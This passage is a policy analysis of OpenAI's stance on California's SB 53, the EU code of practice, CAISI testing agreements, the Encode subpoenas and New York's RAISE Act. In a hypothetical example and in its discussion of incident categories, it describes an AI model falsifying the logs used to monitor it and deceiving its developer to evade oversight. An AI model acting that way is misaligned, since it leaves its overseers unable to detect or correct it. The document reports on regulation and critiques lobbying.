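OpenAI's position on European rules also changed. In March, Lehane had complained that some state laws were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" and could burden American companies and help China. Five months later he proposed a European code as a substitute for state rules. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI had decided to sign the code anyway. Getting credit for that in California would require no extra work, while a Californian copy of European law might. But his appeal to the shared standards of leading democracies is hard to reconcile with the March complaint. PYMNTS also reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European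 Commission to weaken the code before committing to it.

The relief Lehane proposed would have resolved only part of the patchwork problem. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, while Fortune (2025) cited a count of 741 from the R Street Institute, a think tank. Those bills dealt with subjects ranging from deepfakes to discrimination. His proposal covered only frontier model security, so most of them would have remained a problem for AI companies even if Congress had agreed to everything he asked.

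Fortune observed that the voluntary framework would override state laws without setting rules of its own. This supports a criticism that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made after the August letter. According to Transformer, he called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to act as though it cared greatly about federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

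The March submission supports his claim about principles reasonably well, since in it OpenAI described a federal partnership in some detail but proposed no duties for developers. His claim about motive is harder to establish, because a company might sincerely think that a voluntary national programme is better than any state law, for the reasons Kwon had given a year earlier.

### The moratorium

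Between the March submission and the August letter, Congress considered a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed a related question at a Senate hearing on 8 May. Senator Cynthia Lummis asked him how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness, and he said it would be "quite bad". PBS quoted him as saying it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulations". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

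At the end of the hearing, committee chair Ted Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some form of federal preemption. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). He endorsed preemption without taking a position on the learning period. Earlier, Senator Brian Schatz had asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that some policy was good, though he had grown more afraid of it going too far.

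The House passed the moratorium on 22 May as part of the budget bill, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The Senate then defeated it 99 to 1, according to The Hill's *The AI law moratorium isn't dead yet*, and President Trump signed the budget without it on 4 July.

*The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, which The Verge published in June, reported that OpenAI had "lobbied publicly for a moratorium on state laws", citing SB 1047. This probably refers to the March submission, where Lehane uses SB 1047 as an example. If so, it overstates what he asked for. He proposed to preempt one kind of state law, for companies that joined a federal programme. The House moratorium would have covered far more laws and protected companies that had not joined any programme. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for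 a Decade* reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked the White House for preemption, but it was TechNet, a trade group, that specifically suggested a moratorium.

The evidence shows that OpenAI sought federal preemption throughout 2025, but there is less evidence on whether it backed the moratorium itself. Altman's answer to Cruz did not discourage the moratorium.

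OpenAI's approach to California looks more like an addition to its federal campaign than a replacement for it. PYMNTS read the August letter as a turnaround in strategy, with OpenAI giving up on Congress after the moratorium collapsed and turning to the states as the quicker way to uniform rules. That may explain the timing, as the letter came just over five weeks after Trump signed the budget. But OpenAI hadn't given up on Washington. It said so in a blog post the day after the letter, and on 21 August Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) listed it among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation.

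### Timing and Newsom's response

Lehane wrote seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The Senate had passed the bill but the Assembly still had to vote, so legislators had time to change it. According to Transformer, at the end of August they removed the audits required from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Lehane had not explicitly asked for either change, although the higher threshold partly met his request to spare smaller companies. Crediting his letter with either one would be a mistake, because other companies were also lobbying, mostly in private in Senator Wiener's office, where they complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

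Legislators did not adopt the exemption he wanted. The law does have a deemed compliance rule, but it covers only incident reporting, does not include the EU code, and requires more than a signature.

Newsom doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly, and he had little need to take a position while the bill was still in the Legislature. He later signed the bill without the exemption. His office announced that the Department of Technology would consider international standards in its yearly recommendations. California could therefore bring its rules closer to Europe's over time, but developers would have to follow the state's rules in the meantime.

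## Would the EU code or a federal agreement have covered what SB 53 requires?

Neither would have covered all of it. A developer that followed the EU code would have met much of SB 53 and exceeded it in places, but most of its documents would have gone to officials in Brussels instead of to the public or to California. A developer with a CAISI agreement would have let federal staff test its models, which SB 53 does not require, but the agreement would have covered almost none of the law's requirements.

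As signed, SB 53 mainly requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers, and follow its own framework or face a penalty.

### What the EU code covers

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign one without the others, as xAI did with the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory. Lehane did not say which chapters a developer would have to sign, but only the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, deals with the risks SB 53 addresses.

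Under that chapter, signatories promise to write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and the requirements for its contents are in some ways stricter than California's. A company must set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, describe the protections it would need at each level of risk, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and protections, but the developer can comply without specifying how much risk is too much.

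The public would see much less of the European version of the framework. The company sends the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company presumably makes the first judgement about what is necessary. It doesn't have to publish even a summary if all its models are about as safe as an older or already assessed one. In California, a large developer must publish the framework itself on its website. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

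For new models, the code's model report is much fuller than SB 53's transparency report. It includes the company's case for why the risks are acceptable, the limits of its safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. But it sends the report to the AI Office and, again, publishes a summary only where necessary. SB 53 requires the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results, by the day it releases the model.

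The code is weaker on models that never reach the market. Signatories must assess risks while developing a model, but they don't have to submit a model report until they put the model on the market. SB 53 requires companies to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, which cover models used only by their own staff.

The EU code's incident reporting rules are broader than SB 53's, and most of their deadlines are shorter. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. Unlike SB 53, the code requires a report when a model's weights are stolen even if nobody is hurt.

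California's rule goes further than the EU code in two ways. It requires developers to report incidents that pose an imminent danger within 24 hours, and the code has no deadline that short. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. If the model breached no system and hurt nobody, this deception would not clearly fit any of the code's four categories, though the company might have to revise its framework or model report.

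Neither SB 53 nor the EU code makes individual incident reports public. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary. The practical difference is which government receives the reports. California can share them with federal authorities or other state agencies, while the AI Office handles them under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

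The code does least for whistleblowers. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code mentions only as examples of such a culture that a company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against people who go to the authorities. Europe's binding protection comes from a separate EU directive and the national laws that implement it, which would probably be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco. Under SB 53, an engineer there whose job concerns critical safety risks can sue over retaliation and ask a court for an immediate order against it. A large developer must also give anyone who reports a concern anonymously a monthly update on its investigation. It must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

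The last duty, to follow one's own framework, appears in both SB 53 and the code. Signatories to the code promise to carry out their frameworks and to assess regularly whether they have done so. But the safety chapter sets no fines, and the Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the code. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, an explanatory guide, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, get access to models or recall them. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

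SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If California had accepted Lehane's proposal, neither the state attorney general nor the European Commission could have acted against a signatory of the EU code during the first seven months.

### What a CAISI agreement covers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI's original agreement, a memorandum of understanding from August 2024, gave the government access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to give OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements.

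In May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do without them. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST said the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

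This is serious testing, and SB 53 has nothing like it. But NIST did not describe, in either announcement, any duty on companies to publish a framework, report incidents or protect employees, or any penalty for ignoring the testers' findings. The agreements may contain more than NIST has announced, although a penalty would be odd if improvements are voluntary.

SB 53 requires a large developer to say in its transparency report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. A federal evaluation by CAISI would presumably belong there, but it would not replace the disclosure.

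| Duty | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter | CAISI agreement, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with explained redactions | Yes, with stricter contents; full text to the AI Office, public summary only if necessary | None |
| Report on each new model | Published by the day of release | Yes, and fuller; to the AI Office, public summary only if necessary | None, though the government may test the model |
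| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger; not public | Yes, for more kinds of incident, within 2 to 15 days; to the AI Office and national authorities; not public | None |
| Whistleblower protection | A legal right for staff who work on critical safety risks | Only as an example of good practice; separate EU law applies | None |
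| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the chapter; the Commission can act under the AI Act | None |
| Who enforces | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation | European Commission, from August 2026 | Nobody |

### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has annual revenue of $2 billion and trains frontier models. It signs an agreement with CAISI in February and never publishes a safety framework. In May its staff discover that a model they use internally has been falsifying the logs the company uses to monitor it. They conclude that this materially increased the risk of the model escaping their control with catastrophic results. Nobody is hurt. Larkspur retrains the model and tells no one outside the company.

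Larkspur has broken SB 53 twice. It did not publish a framework, and it did not report the incident within 15 days, as it had to because deceiving a developer in this way is a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a court counted one violation of each kind, the maximum would be $2 million, or 0.1 percent of the company's revenue. The fine would be small, but the public would also learn from the lawsuit what had happened. The agreement with CAISI would not be a defence. The law would protect a member of the safety staff who told the attorney general about the logs.

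Under OpenAI's proposal, Larkspur would have complied with California's requirements from the day it signed in February. It would owe the state no framework or report, and the attorney general would have no case. CAISI would learn of the behaviour only if Larkspur reported it or the centre's own tests happened to bring it out, and it could then recommend a fix. The employee would also have less protection. Even if California kept its general whistleblower law, that law mainly protects people who report violations, and a company that the state treats as compliant hasn't violated SB 53.

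The outcome would have been somewhat better if Larkspur had signed the EU code. It would have had to give the AI Office a full framework, and since August 2026 the Commission could have pressed it for one. It might still not have had to report the falsified logs, and Californian officials would have received nothing in either case.

### The case for deemed compliance

Lehane's objection to duplication is strongest for incident reports. From 2027, a company trying to contain one serious cyberattack might also have to check three sets of definitions and report to New York within 72 hours, the AI Office within five days and California within 15 days. A single report that all three accepted would reduce the company's burden, and the public would probably lose little.

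The argument is weaker for the framework and the transparency report. A company that has written a framework for the AI Office can publish it in California with redactions, after adding any of SB 53's ten topics that are missing. A developer can include the information required in the transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that developers commonly publish with a new model. The remaining duty, to make these documents public, duplicates little in the code, because a signatory publishes only a summary, and only sometimes.

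*The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), an essay critical of the letter, partly supports Lehane's point about expert testers. It concedes that California should not be testing models against classified biological threats, but argues that a state can still require companies to publish their safety plans, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The need for federal testing is therefore a reason to have CAISI as well as SB 53.

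A better argument for the European option, which Lehane did not make, is that the code is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A company that fully followed it would decide in advance what level of risk it accepts, bring in outside evaluators or justify their absence, and report more kinds of incidents sooner. A company could satisfy SB 53 by doing much less. If California cared only about how carefully developers manage risk, and not about what Californians get to know, it might reasonably prefer a developer that follows the code to one that does the minimum under state law. But this argument supports accepting proof that a company follows the code, and does little to support a rule that requires only a signature.

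There is now some evidence against the claim that an exemption would encourage companies to work with federal agencies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their 2026 agreements with CAISI although California offered them nothing in return. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering more oversight, possibly including clearance of new models before release. Pressure from Washington may therefore have given the companies the incentive that Lehane wanted California to provide through an exemption.

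Federal agreements may also become more demanding. OpenAI and five other companies signed an AI accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. SB 53 requires no auditor, so a supporter of deemed compliance could fairly say that the accord covers something California dropped. But the companies have only said that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date, and nothing like the accord existed when Lehane wrote.

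### The case against

The most damaging objection is that Lehane was asking California to give more weight to signing the code than the EU gives to years of following it. The European Commission says that companies can show they comply with the AI Act "by adhering to the code", so signing it is not enough. Even adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, as Samwald and colleagues wrote on the chapter's second page.

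*The Safe Harbor Trap* describes this as the difference between harmonisation and substitution. Harmonisation aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, a company that satisfies one set of rules automatically satisfies the other, which then has no force of its own. The essay accuses Lehane of asking for substitution while calling it harmonisation. Its quotations from his letter do not match the letter he sent, which is a serious flaw in a line-by-line critique, but the charge fits his actual request.

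The essay is less accurate about the code, which it describes as mostly requiring companies to give information to regulators and customers on request, with publication optional. Signatories to the safety chapter must send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without being asked, and regulators in Brussels would learn more about a new model than anyone in California would under SB 53. The essay's complaint is valid for the public, which would have lost access to documents that SB 53 guarantees.

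The code's duties also cover only models that a company puts on the European market. A developer that released a model first or only in the United States would owe the AI Office no model report until the model reached Europe. Californians could be using a model that its developer had not reported to either California or the EU, and the developer would still count as compliant in California because it had signed the code.

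A federal agreement carries a different risk because its terms and the agency behind it can change. NIST says it renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements now "reflect updated MOUs". California had no part in those talks. A company that qualified for an exemption under the 2024 terms would presumably have kept it under the new ones, regardless of what they required.

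The centre has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, Congress began asking why the centre's public reports had stopped. CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. California can hardly judge whether a federal arrangement protects its residents as well as its own law does if it can't read the arrangement or the test results.

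In August 2025 nobody could have known that the centre would go through two directors in a few months, but change was clearly possible. The government had already renamed the centre once that year, and OpenAI's agreement with it was voluntary. A careful version of the proposal would have ended the exemption if the agreement lapsed or the tests stopped.

Finally, California would have had no remedy of its own. SB 53 makes it a violation for a company to break a promise in its framework, so the attorney general can sue. He could not sue over a broken promise to the AI Office or to CAISI, even if EU or federal officials chose to overlook it, perhaps for reasons of trade or industrial policy.

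### What SB 53 accepts from other rules

SB 53 includes a form of deemed compliance for incident reports, which lets a developer follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's. Singer and Phillips-Robins called this a novel mechanism and a possible template for coordinating state and federal oversight.

The clause gives Lehane much of what he wanted on duplication. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so a developer could satisfy both governments by reporting an incident once, to federal authorities.

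The clause otherwise differs greatly from his request. The Office of Emergency Services must decide whether the federal standard is close enough to California's and intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and must withdraw its approval if either stops being true. The EU code can't qualify because it isn't federal. A CAISI agreement probably can't either, because it is an arrangement with one company, not a law, regulation or guidance document.

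Signing an agreement is also not enough, because a developer that falls short of the federal standard violates SB 53. A federal agency cannot punish a company for ignoring voluntary guidance, but if California designated that guidance and a large developer chose to follow it, the state attorney general could seek a penalty if the company fell short.

The ten federal practices of October 2026 on AI agents that get around their operators' controls show how hard the equivalence test may be to pass. They are a guidance document, but according to ExecutiveGov they deal only with incidents during training and evaluation. They overlap with two of SB 53's categories, loss of control and deception of the developer. They do not cover a released model that helps someone build a weapon, or stolen weights that lead to a death. The Office of Emergency Services would struggle to call them substantially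 equivalent to the whole of California's reporting rule.

SB 53 also lets developers use outside standards, including European ones, in their safety frameworks. The first of the ten topics a framework must cover is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requires only an explanation, so a developer could probably satisfy it by describing which standards it uses and which it doesn't. But if it writes parts of the EU code into its framework, it must then comply with them under California law. OpenAI can therefore get credit in California for work it does under the code, but only if it publishes its commitments and accepts that the attorney general can enforce them. Lehane's proposal would have given OpenAI credit without either condition.

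SB 53 makes a narrower exception for federal agreements. It does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract forbade a company to disclose a classified test result, for example, the company would not have to publish it. An agreement that only lets CAISI test a model doesn't conflict with SB 53, so the company would still have to produce its framework, transparency reports and incident reports. It's also uncertain whether a memorandum of understanding would count as a contract.

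Federal rules could also affect whom SB 53 covers. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on the law's definitions must align with any definitions in federal law or regulation, as far as this fits SB 53's purposes. The Legislature would still have to pass any change.

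## Did OpenAI oppose or support SB 53 as a bill?

OpenAI did not officially support or oppose SB 53. The Assembly's list of supporters and opponents does not include the company, and it did not endorse the bill before Newsom signed it. But Lehane's August letter asked for an exemption that would have freed OpenAI from most of the bill's duties.

Journalists' accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed OpenAI among its opponents, alongside business groups that wanted a national policy instead. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, listed OpenAI among the companies that did not publicly oppose the bill.

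### The Legislature's lists

SB 53 gave companies little to object to in the spring of 2025, when it contained whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's pre-vote analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, recorded no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). OpenAI's silence in those months is weak evidence of its position, because hardly anyone else was objecting either.

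By July, Wiener had added the main duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, listed two opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups were "opposed unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made the changes they wanted.

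The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection updated its lists of the bill's supporters and opponents for a hearing on 11 September. More than 50 organisations supported the bill, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Five groups opposed it and four more opposed it unless amended. All nine were business associations, so no AI developer had registered opposition under its own name. OpenAI's absence from the lists was therefore normal for a frontier developer.

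Companies can also oppose a bill through their trade associations, but even if OpenAI belonged to one of the nine, it would be a mistake to treat the group's position as OpenAI's. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter whose first complaint was that SB 53 left out small developers of risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lehane, by contrast, had asked the state to spare smaller developers. The three groups also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized, and they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. In the passages the committee quoted, they did not ask for the exemption Lehane wanted.

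Lobbying filings alone cannot show which side OpenAI took, because California requires companies to report which bills they lobby on but not their position. Transformer, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links in the year to August 2025, including Lehane. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with "tech opponents", but that could mean only the trade groups.

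OpenAI president Greg Brockman's political spending is not evidence of the company's position on the bill either, because he spent his own money.

### What OpenAI said when Newsom signed

OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the law had "created a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Becker's Hospital Review. In a longer statement on LinkedIn, Lehane wrote that "we worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to aligning California's standards with federal ones. He added that OpenAI supported a single federal approach, perhaps built on CAISI, over a patchwork of state laws. These passages from Lehane's statement come from *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is hostile to OpenAI but reproduces many of the original texts.

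Readers could take either half as the company's whole position. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Lehane "opposed California's approach" and quoted him as saying that America leads best with "clear, nationwide rules" and that state-by-state regulation creates friction and duplication. The quotation probably comes from the same post, since the argument is the same. It is fair but leaves out his approval of the final text. Radice's remark, on its own, sounds as if the company welcomed the law.

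In these statements, OpenAI accepted the law but rejected the idea that states should write such laws. Radice and Lehane both praised the route to federal standards, which in the signed text covers only incident reports. Neither said that OpenAI supported SB 53. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but it endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before the signing, arguing that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

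### Did OpenAI improve the bill?

Lehane's claim to have "worked to improve" SB 53 is hard to check. Legislators certainly changed the bill a great deal that summer, and the September analysis says they did so to address "opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold, they made these changes:

- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers and auditors lost them.
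- They let developers send summaries of the risks of internally used models to the state in confidence, where the earlier text had required publication.
- They narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading the public about risk.

All of these changes made the bill easier for OpenAI and every other large developer to accept. The committee did not say who had asked for which change. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, and the trade groups thanked Wiener for improvements made over the preceding weeks.

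OpenAI has its best claim to credit for the clause that lets developers follow an approved federal standard when they report incidents. That clause is the part of the law closest to what Lehane asked for in his letter. The committee discussed incident reporting at length in July without mentioning such a clause, then described one in September, so legislators probably added it at about the time of the letter. But the timing doesn't prove that the letter was the reason.

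Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" at Lehane's claim. He said he could tell more about how OpenAI had engaged with the bill but gave no details, so some of the company's lobbying may still be private.

### The subpoenas

Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin personally in early August 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly. Encode had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

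OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, one of its founders, who was suing over its nonprofit mission and governance. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider advising the court) that supported some of Musk's arguments.

Jason Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, later published the list of nine requests. Six of them concerned Musk, his associates or bids to buy OpenAI, though two of the six also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. In the other three, which went well beyond Musk, OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates, everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involvement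 by Musk.

Encode was one of the bill's sponsors, so this last request would have covered its drafts, strategy and exchanges with legislators in the middle of negotiations. thezvi added that because SB 53 was partly a whistleblower bill, the people who had spoken to Encode about it probably included current and former OpenAI staff.

Calvin made the request public on X on 10 October. He told Goldman that he had waited for Newsom to sign because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He alleged that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics", and said that Musk neither funded Encode nor had anything to do with SB 53. He accepted that a subpoena to Encode about Musk might have been in good faith, but he objected to the demand for his own texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode refused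 to hand over any documents, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied.

Kwon answered the same day. He said that a safety group siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He also said that subpoenas were a routine step and that the process server had phoned Calvin ahead of time. In a later post he said that "all documents" was standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. An OpenAI attorney, Ann O'Leary, had already said the wider effort was meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

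Kwon also wrote that the matter was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53". That is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same statement that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53. By his own account, the company wanted to know at least who was paying for the campaign for the bill. It could have learned that from its request for Encode's funders, without also requesting messages about the legislation.

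The choice of targets is better evidence for Kwon's claim. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, all of them critics of the company. Michael Page, a former litigator who used to work at OpenAI and had since campaigned with some of these groups, looked at four of them, including Encode. He wrote that what they had in common was campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure. One of the four was the Midas Project, a watchdog that was also on the Assembly's list of SB 53 supporters. Kwon published the subpoena to its founder, Tyler Johnston, and pointed out that it doesn't mention the bill.

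This pattern suggests that OpenAI was mainly pursuing critics of its restructuring, and that SB 53 came up because Encode worked on both. That does not make the request for Encode's files on the bill more reasonable. Page called it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief, and said that Encode's brief already disclosed who had funded it. The other three groups had filed no brief in the case. Page also reported that OpenAI had asked one of them about SB 1047 and another California bill, so Encode was not the only group asked about legislation.

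Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would explain the breadth of the requests even if OpenAI had no plan to harass the bill's supporters. Kwon could have given this explanation and apologized, but he defended the subpoenas as normal.

### How OpenAI's staff reacted

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied to Calvin's thread on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said that speaking up might put his whole career at risk. He was speaking for himself, and he said his opinions on SB 53 were a separate matter. But he thought OpenAI "can and should work on AI safety bills like SB53", and that there were many productive ways to do so. He compared the episode with the company's earlier use of agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it.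 He wrote that OpenAI had recognised those as a mistake and corrected it, and should have learned never even to seem to target "the little guy".

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

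Transformer reported that at least one OpenAI employee had voiced concern before the thread. In early September, after Miles Brundage had criticised the August letter, the employee wrote in a private post on X of being "concerned about the vibes of what we've been putting out". Kwon said that staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, as they had been over SB 1047. Achiam's post is some evidence that they could, although he plainly didn't think doing so was safe.

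### Has OpenAI "supported" SB 53?

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "has supported" SB 53. A month earlier, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's statement that it supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time.

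OpenAI's wording is defensible only for the signed law. "Has supported" gives no starting date, so a company that began supporting a law after its passage can use the phrase truthfully. Most readers would take it to mean that OpenAI supported the bill when doing so could have helped it pass, and the evidence is against that. OpenAI is missing from the list of more than 50 supporters and from *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements that Senator Wiener's office published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

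Kwon's words are stronger evidence. In October 2025, when critics were accusing OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's advocates, he had good reason to say that the company had backed the bill. Instead, he wrote, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards."

That sentence is accurate about formal positions, but "comments for harmonization" is a generous description of the August letter. thezvi took the letter as proof that OpenAI had opposed the bill. The argument has some force, since a company that asks for an exemption in return for a signature does not want the bill to bind it.

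Still, OpenAI's request for an exemption doesn't show that it wanted the bill to fail. Kwon had opposed SB 1047 outright, but Lehane did not ask Newsom to veto SB 53. The Next Web's headline, which calls SB 53 a law OpenAI "once fought", goes too far, since the fight its article describes was over SB 1047. Unless evidence of harsher private lobbying emerges, the fairest description is that OpenAI sought an exemption from SB 53 while it was a bill and accepted it once it was law.

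## What was OpenAI's stance on New York's RAISE Act?

OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act while it was a bill. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, Chris Lehane welcomed it, though he repeated that a federal law would be better. By then the governor and the legislature had agreed to rewrite it, so he was welcoming a much milder law than the one passed in June. Separately, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that spent about $8 million against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

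### The June 2025 text

The bill that both houses passed in June resembled SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered smaller models trained using a large model or its output to have similar abilities (distillation), if the computing cost more than $5 million. The main duties fell on any company that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, whatever its revenue.

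Those companies would have had to publish a safety protocol, review it every year, and test each model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

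The bill would have barred a company from releasing a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in a second Mondaq article. It didn't say how much risk was unreasonable, so regulators or courts would have had to decide. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, put the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

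### How Hochul rewrote it

Hochul left the bill unsigned for six months. It would have lapsed if she had not acted by the end of the year, so the sponsors had to strike a deal in December or risk losing it.

Hochul opened with a proposal almost identical to SB 53 and treated it as her best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. She and legislators seemed to have reached a stalemate before the legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quoted, Hochul objected that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Tech and AI lobbyists had also been pushing for the Californian model, arguing that state laws should be uniform to give companies certainty, Axios reported.

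| | June 2025 text | Final text | Final text compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
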